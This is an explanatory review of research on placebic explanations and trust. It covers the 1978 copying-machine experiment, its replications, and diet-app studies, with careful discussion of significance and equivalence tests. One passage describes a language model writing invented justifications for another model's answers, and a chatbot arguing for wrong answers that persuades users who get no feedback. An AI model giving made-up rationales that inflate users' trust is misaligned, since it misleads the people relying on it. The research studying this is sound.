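# Uninformative Explanations and Trust in Algorithms

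## What counts as an uninformative explanation, and how its effect is measured

An uninformative explanation is a statement that has the form of a reason but gives the reader no useful information. Psychologists have studied such statements in requests between people since the 1970s. Since about 2019, computer scientists have studied them in software, where a prediction or recommendation often comes with a line of text or some shading that supposedly shows how the system reached it. They ask whether people trust an algorithm more, or follow it more often, merely because its output comes with a reason. The question matters to explainable AI, the field that develops ways to show how a model reaches its output, because many studies in that field judge an explanation by how users say they feel about it.

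In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) gave people one of three versions of a diet app. The app takes a person's age, weight, height and goal, and recommends a meal with two alternatives. One version gives no reason for the recommendation. Another says the recommended meal will bring the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The third gives the informative reason that the app has worked out calories and nutritional values from the user's personal details.

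The sentence about the algorithm is a placebic explanation, a term from "placebo" that goes back to a 1978 experiment at a copying machine. It gives users no new information because they already know that an algorithm picks the meals. The sentence about calories is the real explanation, meaning that it describes how the output came about, though the description may be false. Eiband and colleagues' app was a mock-up with simulated recommendations, so even its real explanation described calculations that the app never made.

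### Five kinds of poor explanation

Studies of "placebic", "meaningless" or "random" explanations often lump together things that differ a good deal.

The simplest kind of uninformative explanation restates facts the user already knows. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), people practised choosing the age at which someone should claim US retirement benefits. After the screen had shown that the best age was 70, users read a placebic message that filing at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run. Another kind is the circular justification, which uses the source of an output as proof of its quality, as in the diet app, where the meal is best because the algorithm chose it.

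Random highlighting imitates a heatmap, which shades the words or image regions said to have mattered most to a model's output. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used a program that classifies hotel reviews as genuine or fake by giving every word a numerical weight. For the true heatmap, they shaded the ten words in a review with the largest weights, whether those weights counted toward genuine or fake, and used darker shading for larger weights. For the random version, they highlighted the same number of words, chosen at random.

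Irrelevant material may make sense in itself but does not explain the output it accompanies. For example, a forecast of one week's electricity use might come with an explanation written for a different week, or with a true remark about how electricity meters work.

Finally, some explanations give plausible but invented reasons, and chatbots produce many of these. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, took one language model's answers to hard science problems and had a second model write arguments that the answers were correct. The second model had no part in producing the answers, so its arguments could not be a record of how the first model reached them.

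Only restatements and circular justifications are strictly empty, since they would be just as true if the algorithm had worked quite differently. A random heatmap implies that the highlighted words drove the prediction, which is false except by luck. An invented reason is false, or at best unfounded, as an account of the model, even if the chemistry in it is correct. Irrelevant material falls between empty and false. An off-topic remark may be true but useless, whereas an explanation borrowed from another case becomes false when the reader applies it to this one. Shymanski and colleagues count tautologies and off-topic statements as placebic, and treat random, misleading and false explanations separately as generally unsuitable for a baseline.

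If trust falls when people see a random heatmap, they may be reacting to what looks like a mistake, such as shading "the" and "of" in a review. A restatement has no such mistake to notice, so the fall in trust is weak evidence about how people respond to empty explanations.

Faithfulness, another separate property, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual test for images: remove the pixels that the heatmap ranks as most important, a few at a time, and watch the model's score for its answer. The bigger the drop, the more faithful the heatmap. The test involves no human readers. A printout of every parameter in the model would be entirely faithful but, as Colin and colleagues note, far too complex for a user to understand. A faithfulness score can therefore detect an explanation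 that is wrong about the model, but not one that gives the reader no information.

### Three groups and two effects

The standard experiment assigns people at random to one of three groups, which see the same outputs with no explanation, a placebic explanation or a real one. Two subtractions then give the quantities of interest:

- effect of presence = outcome with a placebic explanation − outcome with none
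- effect of content = outcome with a real explanation − outcome with a placebic one

Suppose, with invented figures, that 50% of people follow an algorithm's advice when it comes without a reason, 62% when it comes with an uninformative reason, and 66% when it comes with an informative one. Adding an uninformative reason raises the rate by 12 percentage points, which is the effect of presence. Making the reason informative raises it by another 4, which is the effect of content, so presence accounts for three quarters of the total gain.

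A study with only the "none" and "real" groups would have found 50% and 66% and reported that explanations raise reliance by 16 points. That would be correct, but 16 is the sum of the two effects, and the sum fits any number of splits. The empty reason might have produced all 16 points or none of them. It might even have put people off: had 45% followed the advice with an empty reason, presence would have cost 5 points and content would have gained 21. This is why Eiband and colleagues proposed placebic explanations as a baseline for the field. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, included such a control in a study of electricity forecasts and concluded that the presence of explanatory text, and not its content, had raised readers' stated confidence. (The readers were language models standing in for people, so the result is only a hint about human readers.)

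Colin and colleagues' data give an example of this subtraction in which the effect of presence is negative. They trained an image classifier to tell huskies from wolves on biased pictures, so that it relied on the background (snow or grass) and ignored the animal. People studied examples of its decisions, then predicted its output on new pictures with no explanation on screen. Those who had seen only the examples were right 61.6% of the time, averaged over three tests. Those who had also seen heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a common method, scored 82.5%. A control group, who saw shading computed from the picture without using the model, scored 58.6%. The effect of presence (control minus no shading) was therefore about −3 points, and the effect of content (Grad-CAM minus control) was about +24. With roughly 30 people per group, the small negative effect could easily be chance, and on a second set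 of pictures, of leaves, the control group scored slightly higher than the group with no shading. The large effect is less likely to be chance. Colin and colleagues call the control critical because, without it, the improvement might be explained by any shading making people pay more attention to the task.

### What the experiments record

"Trust" in this literature covers several measurements, some of them behavioural. Compliance is doing what a request asks, such as letting a stranger use the copying machine first. Reliance is how often people follow the algorithm's output when they make decisions. Lai and Tan measured it as the share of reviews on which a participant gave the same verdict as the machine. When the answer is a number, researchers can use "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the gap between their first guess and the advice.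 Someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 from the algorithm and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of one half.

Other measurements come from questionnaires. Reported trust is how much a person agrees with statements such as "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations". Perceived accuracy is their estimate of how often the system is right, and satisfaction is whether they liked the system or its explanations. Researchers test learning by removing the explanations and having people do the task unaided or predict what the model will do.

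Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue that studies of explanation and trust may disagree partly because they confuse trust, an attitude, with reliance, a behaviour. Lai and Tan used "trust" to mean reliance, while other researchers use it for a survey score. Trust and reliance are only loosely related. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, participants' stated trust in the AI correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow it, so trust scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in following. Workload, risk and people's confidence in their own judgement also affect reliance.

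The measures can give very different results, as an invented example shows. An algorithm for flagging suspicious invoices flags only the large ones. Clerks decide whether to act on each flag, then predict which of ten new invoices the algorithm will flag.

| Explanation | Reported trust (1–7) | Flags followed, of 10 | Correct predictions, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Placebic | 5 | 6 | 5 |
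| Real | 3 | 4 | 9 |

The empty explanation makes the clerks feel better about the tool but doesn't change how they act, because they already have firm views about invoices. The real explanation shows them how crude the rule is, so they trust the tool less and rely on it less, but their understanding nearly doubles. A researcher would conclude that the real explanation had failed if they used only a questionnaire, but that it had worked very well if they tested learning.

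### "No significant difference" and "the same"

The most quotable claim in this field is that an empty explanation works as well as a real one, which means that the content has no effect. An ordinary significance test can't establish this, because it only measures how surprising the data would be if the true difference were zero. If the data would not be surprising, there may be no difference, or the study may have been too small or its data too variable to detect one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call confusing these two cases one of the most widespread misreadings in science.

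If the earlier invented figures of 62% and 66% came from two groups of 50 people, with one decision per person, the 4-point difference would be far from statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, would run from about −15 to +23 points, so this "null" result would be compatible with a real explanation raising reliance by 20 points.

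An equivalence test checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin set in advance. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual procedure of two one-sided tests. With a margin of 10 points, the first test checks whether the data rule out a true difference of +10 or more, and the second checks whether they rule out one of −10 or less. If both are ruled out at the 5% level, the results count as equivalent. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin gives the same decision.

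With 50 people per group, that interval is about −12 to +20 points, so the study has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. With 1,000 per group, it narrows to 0.5 to 7.5 points, and the two explanations count as equivalent, although the difference is still not significant on the ordinary test. With 2,000 per group, the difference is significant, but the explanations still count as equivalent because the real one does better by an amount the researchers had declared too small to matter.

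The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin chosen. At 5 points, even the study with 2,000 people per group would fail to show equivalence. Tomek and colleagues say there is no universal rule for choosing the margin and ask researchers to state and justify their choice. Narrower margins also require more participants. By Lakens's figures, an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence takes 70 people per group for a margin of half a standard deviation and 429 for a fifth, assuming the true difference is zero. Eiband and colleagues had ten per group. In a chess experiment, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), Shymanski and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction between placebic and useful explanations and took this to mean that users were equally satisfied. In the retirement-benefits study they added equivalence tests, which are the appropriate way to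 support such a conclusion.

### When trust rises for wrong answers too

Whether more reliance helps depends on how often the algorithm is right. Suppose an uninformative explanation makes people follow another 10 of every 100 outputs, right and wrong alike. If the algorithm is right 70% of the time, they accept seven more correct answers and three more errors. If it is right 40% of the time, they accept four more correct answers and six more errors. The explanation increases reliance equally in both cases, and it doesn't help users tell which case they are in or which outputs are wrong. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish agreement with an AI from appropriate reliance, which is the ability to tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice and act accordingly. Their review excluded studies that measured only agreement.

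Even explanations with content often fail this standard. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that explanations increased reliance on a language model's correct and incorrect answers alike. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The study found no evidence that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

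Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those that a user judges correct. Their participants saw equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and judged 57% of them correct without an explanation and 66% with an argument for the answer. But false trust fell slightly, from 47% to 44%, because most of the additional answers they accepted were right. A rise in acceptance therefore does not establish a rise in false trust. This result conflicts with the paper's statement that such explanations increase false trust, though both false-trust figures are uncertain because each group had only 25 people.

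Experience corrects misplaced trust only if people find out when they were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that always argued for the right answer or one that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot that was always right came to persuade them 67% of the time, and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the chatbot that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that was always wrong 48%.

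## The copying-machine experiment and attempts to repeat it

The comparison between no reason, an empty reason and a real reason began at a copying machine in New York. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978, *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*) reported three field experiments on how much people think about what others tell them. Most theories in social psychology assumed that people do think about it, but Langer and colleagues suspected that even a conversation between two strangers could be habitual, much as typing is.

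In the first experiment, the experimenter sat at a library table within sight of the copier at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. When someone had put their papers on the machine and was about to pay, the experimenter walked over and asked to go first. All 120 adults approached this way heard "Excuse me, I have 5 pages" (or 20 pages), followed by "May I use the xerox machine". They were randomly assigned to hear nothing more, "because I have to make copies", or "because I'm in a rush".

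The clause about making copies is the original placebic explanation, since people use a copier to make copies. Being in a rush served as the real reason because it distinguishes one person's claim on the machine from another's.

Langer and colleagues also divided the requests into small and big favours. A favour was small if the person at the machine had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and big if they had fewer.

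### The script and its prediction

If people take in the information they hear, the request with no reason and the request with the empty reason should work equally well, because they convey the same information. Only the request that mentions being in a rush could have a different effect.

Langer and colleagues predicted instead that the empty reason would work as well as the real one, and that both would work better than no reason. They supposed that people have a script for such encounters, a stored sequence of what normally happens, which they wrote as "Favor X + Reason Y → Comply". Someone following the script notices that a reason was given but doesn't examine it. The researchers called this behaviour mindless, meaning that people overlook details that matter because the situation looks familiar and they assume it is just like the last one.

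They expected people to stop following the script when the favour was large. A long wait gives people a motive to listen, and anyone who listens will notice that "I have to make copies" is not a reason. People should therefore agree to a large favour no more often when given the empty reason than when given none, and most often when given the real reason.

The paper gives the proportion who complied and the size of each group, from which the head counts follow:

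| Favour | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | .60 (9 of 15) | .93 (14 of 15) | .94 (15 of 16) |
| Big | .24 (6 of 25) | .24 (6 of 25) | .42 (10 of 24) |
| Both sizes together | .375 (15 of 40) | .50 (20 of 40) | .625 (25 of 40) |

For small favours, giving an empty reason instead of none raised compliance by 33 percentage points, and giving a real reason added less than one point more. For big favours, an empty reason made no difference, but a real one raised compliance by 18 points. Langer and colleagues had predicted this pattern.

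Langer, Blank and Chanowitz were more careful about the meaning of "mindlessness" than their title suggests. They wrote that people must process something, or no script would start. They also allowed that their subjects may have been thinking about something other than what the experimenters considered relevant, and they knew of no method that could determine whether this was so.

### How firm the numbers are

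The famous 93% is 14 people out of 15. In groups this small, a few people can change the result, so it helps to estimate how much the figures might have varied by chance.

The bottom row of the table covers all participants. An empty reason raised compliance from 37.5% to 50%, and a real one raised it to 62.5%, so half of the total gain came from giving any reason at all and half from giving a real one. The standard error of a difference is roughly how much it would vary if someone repeated the experiment many times, and a difference smaller than about two standard errors could easily be chance. The gain from the empty reason is 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11 points. The paper's overall test of wording was also borderline. Langer and colleagues reported an F statistic of 3.02 with "p < .05", but with their sample that value gives a p of about .053.

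The small favour looks better. For a proportion *p* in a group of *n* people, the squared standard error is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and for a difference between two groups the squares add up:

√(0.60 × 0.40/15 + 0.93 × 0.07/15) ≈ 0.14

The difference of 0.33 is a little over twice that. By this estimate, the true effect of the empty reason on small favours could be anywhere from about 6 to about 61 percentage points.

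The formula is an approximation, however, and it works badly when only one person in a group of 15 refuses. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. Of the 30 people who heard either no reason or the empty one, 23 complied and 7 refused. If the 7 refusals fell at random across the two groups, a split at least as uneven as the observed one would occur about 8% of the time (p = .08), which misses the usual 5% threshold. If one more person had refused after hearing the empty reason, p would have been .21. With 9 of 15 complying when they heard no reason, the result would have met the threshold only if all 15 had complied when they heard the empty one. Because the study could detect only very large effects, it would tend to exaggerate any effect it detected.

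Langer and colleagues did report a significant result for small favours, F(1, 114) = 6.35, p < .05, but it came from a different comparison. Following their theory, they treated empty and real reasons as equivalent and compared those two groups combined with the group that heard no reason. Of the people who heard a reason, 29 of 31 agreed, compared with 9 of 15 who heard none, and Fisher's test gives a p of about .01. They planned this comparison in advance, and it is good evidence that giving some reason works better than giving none.

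Combining the two groups that heard a reason gives weaker evidence about the empty reason, because about half of those people heard the real one, about the rush, and nobody doubts that a real reason can persuade. Suppose 12 of 15 people had complied with the empty reason and all 16 with the real one. The combined comparison would still have been significant, even though the difference between the 12 who complied with the empty reason and the 9 who complied without any reason could easily be due to chance (p = .43).

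The claim that effort restores attention needs more than an effect on small favours. It needs the effect to be larger for small favours than for big ones, which statisticians call an interaction:

(0.93 − 0.60) − (0.24 − 0.24) = 0.33

This estimate combines the errors of four groups, so its standard error is larger, about 0.19, and it is less than two standard errors from zero. An empty reason that adds about 14 points whatever the size of the favour would fit the data nearly as well as one that works only on small favours. With 25 people per group, the two identical rates of 24% are also compatible with a true difference of more than 20 points in either direction. The other half of the argument about effort is the real reason's advantage with big favours, which also fell short of significance in the paper (p between .05 and .10).

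The claim that an empty reason is as good as a real one comes from the near-tie between 93% agreement with an empty reason and 94% with a real one. The 90% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −14 to +15 points, so the result would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. There was also little room for a difference to show, because 14 of 15 people said yes to the empty reason and even a perfect reason could have added only seven points. The real reason did do better with big favours, where there was plenty of room.

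### Who counted as being asked a small favour

Each person was randomly assigned a wording, so comparisons along a row of the table are fair. Comparisons between the rows are less secure, because the size of the favour depended partly on the person being asked. An experimenter with 5 pages was asking a big favour of someone with 3, while one with 20 pages was asking a small favour of someone with 30. The people in the top row were therefore those with longer copying jobs, and they may have differed in other ways from those in the bottom row.

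Mark Liberman, a linguist, pointed to one such difference in a 2009 Language Log post, *Generalization and truth*. The copier's users were presumably a mix of students, faculty and office staff, who might have differed in how much they had to copy, how rushed they were and how they behaved at the machine. If office staff had the long jobs and were also used to giving way, compliance in the top row would be high for reasons unrelated to the size of the favour.

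The experimenters may also have influenced the results. A woman who did not know the hypotheses ran half of the sessions, and a man who knew them ran the rest. He could have unintentionally asked a little more warmly when he expected people to agree. The woman got significantly more compliance, but the two differed in both sex and knowledge of the hypotheses, so the gap can't be attributed to either. Langer and colleagues combined the sessions after finding no sign that the effect of wording depended on the experimenter. They did not publish separate rates for each experimenter, so readers can't check whether the 33-point difference appeared in the woman's sessions.

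Liberman also noted that the request without a reason was shorter than the others. A longer request may seem more polite, or may take more nerve to refuse. He suggested that the empty reason was so odd that people might have granted a small favour out of pity, amusement or reluctance to argue. All of these would raise compliance among people who were listening closely. The experiment recorded only whether people said yes, so it can't separate inattention from these other explanations.

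### Senseless letters and memos

The other two experiments in the 1978 paper tested whether people comply more readily with a pointless written request when it looks like the ones they usually get. Neither experiment used an empty reason.

In the second experiment, Langer and colleagues posted a meaningless five-question survey to 40 people picked from the Manhattan telephone directory and 40 picked from its listing of physicians. One question asked whether the subway or the bus was more enjoyable. The cover letter, which had no letterhead, either requested or demanded a reply and was either signed or unsigned. The researchers assumed that signed requests and unsigned demands were the normal forms, and that physicians, who get a lot of mail, would respond to them by habit.

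Among the physicians, 55% returned the survey when the letter had a normal form and 32% when it did not. In the other group, 20% returned it when the form was normal and 37% when it was unusual. The reported significant result compares physicians who got a normal letter with everyone else combined. Among physicians alone, the difference (11 of 20 against 6 of 19) gives a p of about .20 on Fisher's test. Langer and colleagues suggested afterwards that the normal forms might be different for people who get written instructions from a boss.

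Before the third experiment, the researchers collected 83 memos from the wastepaper baskets of 20 secretaries at the Graduate Center to find the form memos usually took, and 68% were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo that contained only an instruction to return it to Room 238, which did not exist. Of the 10 secretaries whose memo was an unsigned request, 9 sent it back, compared with 18 of the 30 who received one of the other three forms. The paper reports this difference as significant, t(38) = 1.78, p < .05, but that is true only of a one-sided test, since the two-sided p is about .08.

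Langer and colleagues reasoned that anyone who thought about the memo would have ignored it. But returning a sheet of paper through internal mail takes almost no effort, and a secretary who ignores an instruction from an unknown office takes a small risk. Secretaries who thought about the memo might well have sent it back, and 60% of those who received it in an unusual format did.

### Bad reasons and the reply

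*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) used the same kind of request at copying machines to test whether any reason will do, even a bad one. Some reasons were within the asker's control, such as "because I don't want to wait", and others were not, such as "because I feel really sick". In the first study, with 82 people, fewer complied when the reason was controllable than when it was uncontrollable.

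The second and third studies, with 42 and 96 people, compared controllable reasons with the wordings from 1978. The controllable reasons led to less compliance than the original requests, and neither study reproduced the 1978 result. In a fourth study, Folkes gave 69 undergraduates instructions meant to make them think harder about the requests, and interpreted their pattern of compliance as a sign that they had processed the requests in depth.

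These results rule out the simplest version of the script. "Because I don't want to wait" contains "because" and comes where a reason would go, but it still put people off, so some of them must have understood what it meant.

The results do not rule out a weaker version of the claim, that people half-listen. They might notice rudeness, as in "I don't want to wait", or a mention of illness, but miss that a harmless phrase has no content. Folkes's failure to reproduce the 1978 result bears on this more directly, but it is not strong evidence that the effect is absent, because the second study had about a third as many people as the original, which was itself too small.

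Langer, Chanowitz and Blank replied in the same journal in 1985 that the new results gave them no reason to change their position that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. They thought the larger task was to specify the conditions under which mindlessness occurs.

The reply is fair to the 1978 paper, which had predicted an effect for small favours only. But it rests the theory on the interaction between the reason given and the size of the favour, which is the least certain estimate in the original data. It also makes the theory hard to refute, because researchers can attribute an empty reason's success to mindlessness and its failure to attention. They can test the theory only if they specify beforehand when people will act mindlessly, as Langer and colleagues did with the size of the favour.

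### A direct replication and some looser ones

Key, Edlund, Sagarin and Bizer repeated the experiment with students more than thirty years after the original. According to *Would you give way at the photocopier?* (2009), a blog summary of their paper, they reproduced the result with 129 participants and looked for personality traits that might make people more susceptible.

One trait was need for cognition, the degree to which someone enjoys thinking hard. People who score high on it tend to resist persuasion, so if empty reasons work because people aren't thinking, high scorers should give way less often. They gave way just as often as low scorers. This is evidence against the mindlessness account but doesn't refute it, since someone who enjoys thinking hard may still pay no attention at a copier. The other trait was self-monitoring, the habit of checking one's own behaviour against social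 rules. Key and colleagues expected high scorers to give way more often, to avoid a scene, but they gave way less often. The blog suggests this was because these students had been told to fetch photocopies and cared about completing the task. Unlike the people in 1978, they had not come to the machine on their own business.

*Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use* (Heino, Knittle and colleagues, 2018) gives the size of the replicated effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Compared with no reason, compliance was 0.67 higher with the empty reason and 0.69 higher with the real one. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

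This is the best evidence that an empty reason can raise compliance with a request, and it again shows almost no effect of content. But if the three groups were equal in size, the 95% interval around 0.67 would run from roughly 0.2 to 1.1, so the true effect might be modest. Key and colleagues also excluded 34 of their original 163 participants for various reasons, which could have shifted the result if those excluded differed from those kept. In 2018, Heino and colleagues knew of no other published direct replication.

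They also calculated effect sizes for looser tests of the same idea, including a 1995 experiment by Slugoski and a 1998 one by Pollock and colleagues. In the 1998 experiment, the effect of a reason on small requests depends on whether the calculation includes an extra group that heard a persuasive message. The first six rows below show the effect sizes they calculated, and the last is derived from the results of their own trial.

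| Experiment | Comparison | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues, small favour | reasons against none | 0.87 |
| Langer and colleagues, big favour | reasons against none | 0.13 |
| Folkes | reasons against none | −0.03 |
| Slugoski | reasons, small request / large request | 0.15 / 0.21 |
| Pollock and colleagues | reasons, small request | 0.22 or 0.43 |
| Key and colleagues | placebic reason against none | 0.67 |
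| Heino and colleagues | reason in a text message against none | 0.04 |

Most of the figures after 1978 are well below the original 0.87. Slugoski's slightly contradict the idea that effort restores attention, since reasons helped a little more with large requests than with small ones, although a gap of 0.06 means little. The rows also don't all measure the same thing. Several mix real and empty reasons, and Folkes's mixes sympathetic reasons with off-putting ones, which could cancel out. Only the replication by Key and colleagues isolates the effect of a reason's presence.

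### Reminders by text message

The trial by Heino and colleagues is the largest in the table and the only one with an equivalence test. It was part of a study of physical activity among students at Finnish vocational schools. The students had agreed to use an accelerometer, a motion sensor worn on the waist, for seven days. Many students in an earlier pilot had not worn theirs long enough, and often said they had forgotten to put it on.

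Of 375 students, 280 accepted daily text reminders. Heino and colleagues randomly assigned each of them to receive either bare reminders or reminders that opened with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious" or "Because the data you gather is highly valued". They put "because" near the start so that it would appear in the phone's preview even if the student never opened the message.

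Over the week, students who got reasons wore the device for an average of 4,550 minutes, compared with 4,480 for those who got only reminders. The difference was 70 minutes, with a 90% confidence interval from −262 to 402. The whole interval lies inside the margin Heino and colleagues had set, 0.3 standard deviations or about eight hours, so the two kinds of message count as equivalent. The reasons could still have increased wear time by as much as an hour a day, which some researchers would welcome.

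They report a flaw in their procedure. They had planned for about 140 students, found no difference, and then recruited a second wave with the same messages. Looking at the results before deciding whether to continue distorts ordinary p-values. They therefore added a Bayesian analysis, which depends less on when data collection stops. It compared students who got reasons, bare reminders or no reminders. The data were about 12 times as likely if all three groups had the same average as if all three averages differed.

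Heino and colleagues concluded that research on the power of "because" may be a "degenerating research programme", a term from the philosophy of science for a theory that survives by adding exceptions. Their trial counts against the broad claim that reasons increase compliance, but it has much less bearing on the copier experiment. The trial had no placebic group, and its reasons, though vague, had some content, so it estimated the combined effect of giving a reason and of what the reason said. The students had also already agreed to wear the device, and no one was standing in front of them waiting for an answer. Their obstacle was forgetting, which a reason does little to prevent.

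### How the big favour dropped out

The best-known account of the experiment leaves out half of the table. Daniel Kahneman presented it to a wide audience of economists in 2003, in the published version of his Nobel lecture. He wrote that people rejected requests without a reason, but that "almost any statement that had the general form of an explanation was accepted".

Liberman checked Kahneman's account against the data. People still granted 37.5% of requests that gave no reason, including 60% of those for small favours. They refused half of the requests that gave an empty reason, including 76% of those for big favours. In Liberman's view, Kahneman had turned a difference between two group averages into a rule about how everyone behaves.

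A reader of Language Log defended Kahneman by arguing that a passing reference in a review has to simplify, and that only the small favours were relevant to his point about people failing to monitor their own thinking. That would excuse leaving out the big favours but not the statement about requests without a reason, since most people granted those too when the favour was small.

Robert Cialdini's *Influence*, a popular book on persuasion, correctly reports compliance rates of 60% and 93% for the small favour, a request to copy five pages, but credits the difference to the single word "because". The experiment can't separate the effect of the word from that of the clause after it or the greater length of the request. Both groups that heard "because" also heard a longer request with a clause after the word, and no group heard a reason without "because", such as "I'm in a rush, may I use the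 machine?"

Academic authors have also generalised from the study. *Whispering sweet nothings* (2019), a review of how salespeople undermine home loan disclosures, cites it to support the claim that explanations often need not explain anything to convince people. But a mortgage is not a small favour, and if the 1978 theory is right, borrowers should listen to what an explanation says. Even Heino and colleagues, who criticise the retellings, describe the small favour as five pages instead of ten. The experimenters asked to copy 5 or 20 pages, and neither number alone determined whether the favour was small. The trade site Silicon Canals is more accurate than most and gives all six rates.

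Accounts of the experiment that leave out the big favour lose the theory's most useful prediction, which is that an empty reason works when little is at stake and stops working when compliance becomes burdensome. Someone who knows only the short version would expect an empty reason to work everywhere, including on a person deciding whether to follow an algorithm's advice about their diet or pension.

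## Empty reasons in a diet app and a mathematics app

The copying-machine experiment dealt with requests between strangers. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues applied its three conditions to software. They believed theirs was the first user study of whether people trust an intelligent system as much when its explanation is empty as when it is real. They chose a diet app, an everyday product with little at stake, as a counterpart to the small favour in the 1978 experiment, where an empty reason had worked about as well as a real one.

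The diet study is only loosely parallel to the copier study. People who agreed at the copier had to wait longer for their own copies, while participants in the diet study gave up nothing by following the app, since they were choosing meals for someone else.

### Planning meals for a mother

Eiband and colleagues invited 30 people aged 22 to 43, all with a background in IT, to their lab and randomly assigned ten to each version of the app. Participants had to imagine planning meals for their mother, a 47-year-old nurse who wanted to lose 4 to 6 kg in three months. She liked salad least and would rather eat something else, "as long as it does not affect the result too much". For lunch, the app recommended a salad.

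The explanations started as soon as participants entered the mother's details. In the placebic version, the reason given for asking her age, weight and height was that "the algorithm takes them into account". In the real version, it was that "the algorithm uses them to calculate several numbers", followed by a list of those numbers, such as her body mass index and minimum calorie intake. Other pairs of texts were more alike. When the app asked about the mother's goal, the real reason was hardly more informative than the placebic one. The placebic reason was that the algorithm could then adjust the plan, and the real reason was that it could take the goal into account for the plan and its nutritional values.

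After choosing the meals, participants explained their choices and then filled in a questionnaire. The table shows their responses to "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", the average score (from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree"), and the number who chose the salad.

| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Agree | 2 | 6 | 4 |
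| Neutral | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Disagree | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The presence of an explanation has an effect of 1.3 points on reported trust, and its content has an effect of 0.4. Presence accounts for the whole difference in the salad measure, which tests reliance.

### How much ten people per group can show

Eiband and colleagues described their results without testing them for significance, because the groups were small. The published counts allow a rough check. Two of the ten people without an explanation agreed or strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with nine of the ten who saw a placebic one. Fisher's exact test gives a p of about .005 for that difference, so chance alone probably doesn't account for it. Several other questions show gaps of similar size.

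The paper's more striking suggestion is that placebic explanations may produce trust similar to that from real ones, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.4-point effect of content runs from about −0.1 to 0.9, so real explanations could raise trust by almost a full point more than placebic ones on a five-point scale. Six of the ten people in the real group also gave the highest possible answer, which left little room for a bigger difference.

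The paper compares the groups by their medians, which hide some of the variation. When asked whether the algorithm helped them achieve their goals, the placebic and real groups both had a median of 4. But four people agreed in the group with no explanation, six in the placebic group and nine in the real group. On this question, the content of the explanation seems to have mattered at least as much as its presence.

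Eight of the ten people in the placebic group agreed that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, although the app had told them almost nothing about it. In the real group, six people agreed, four of them strongly. Nobody in the placebic group agreed strongly, so the real explanation may have given some people more confidence. Even so, a designer who relied on this question would have learned little about whether users understood the app.

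The order of events could have widened the gap in trust. All ten people in the group without an explanation had just told the experimenter why they turned down the recommended salad, so they may have been reluctant to say on paper that they trusted the algorithm's recommendations.

### Why four people chose the salad

The biggest problem is that the text accompanying the meals in the placebic version combined the circular reason with a promise that users would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal. The group without an explanation never saw that promise.

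This endorsement matters a great deal because the mother was willing to eat salad if avoiding it would hurt her results too much. Participants without an explanation knew that she disliked salad and that the app recommended it, but not what she would lose by eating something else. All ten chose another meal and gave her dislike as the reason. Participants in the placebic group had been told that the salad would bring the best result, so anyone who read that sentence carefully and believed it would have had a sensible reason to choose the salad.

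Participants' reasons fit this account. The four in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. Three others said they knew they had been promised a better result from the algorithm but did not want to go against her tastes. The remaining three thought they had too little information to ignore her preferences. At least seven of the ten had therefore understood the promise, and the other three seem to have noticed how little information they had been given, so their responses do not look mindless in Langer's sense.

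The real version contained the same promise, so the promise can't explain a difference between the placebic and real groups. But it also included how certain the system was about its recommendation. The four people who chose the salad in that group cited the high certainty. Five others turned it down despite the certainty because the advantage over the alternatives seemed too small. None of the reasons reported in the paper involved calories or nutritional values, which were supposed to make the explanation real.

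The equal counts of four therefore don't show that an empty reason persuades as well as an informative one, because both groups saw a promise but only one also saw a certainty rating. A fourth group could have read only that the recommended meal would bring the best result, with no "since" clause, to separate the effect of the endorsement from that of the reason. If four people in that group had also chosen the salad, the empty reason would have added nothing. The salad result is weak evidence in any case, because a split of 0 and 4 between two groups of ten gives a p of about .09.

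### Exercises recommended to teenagers

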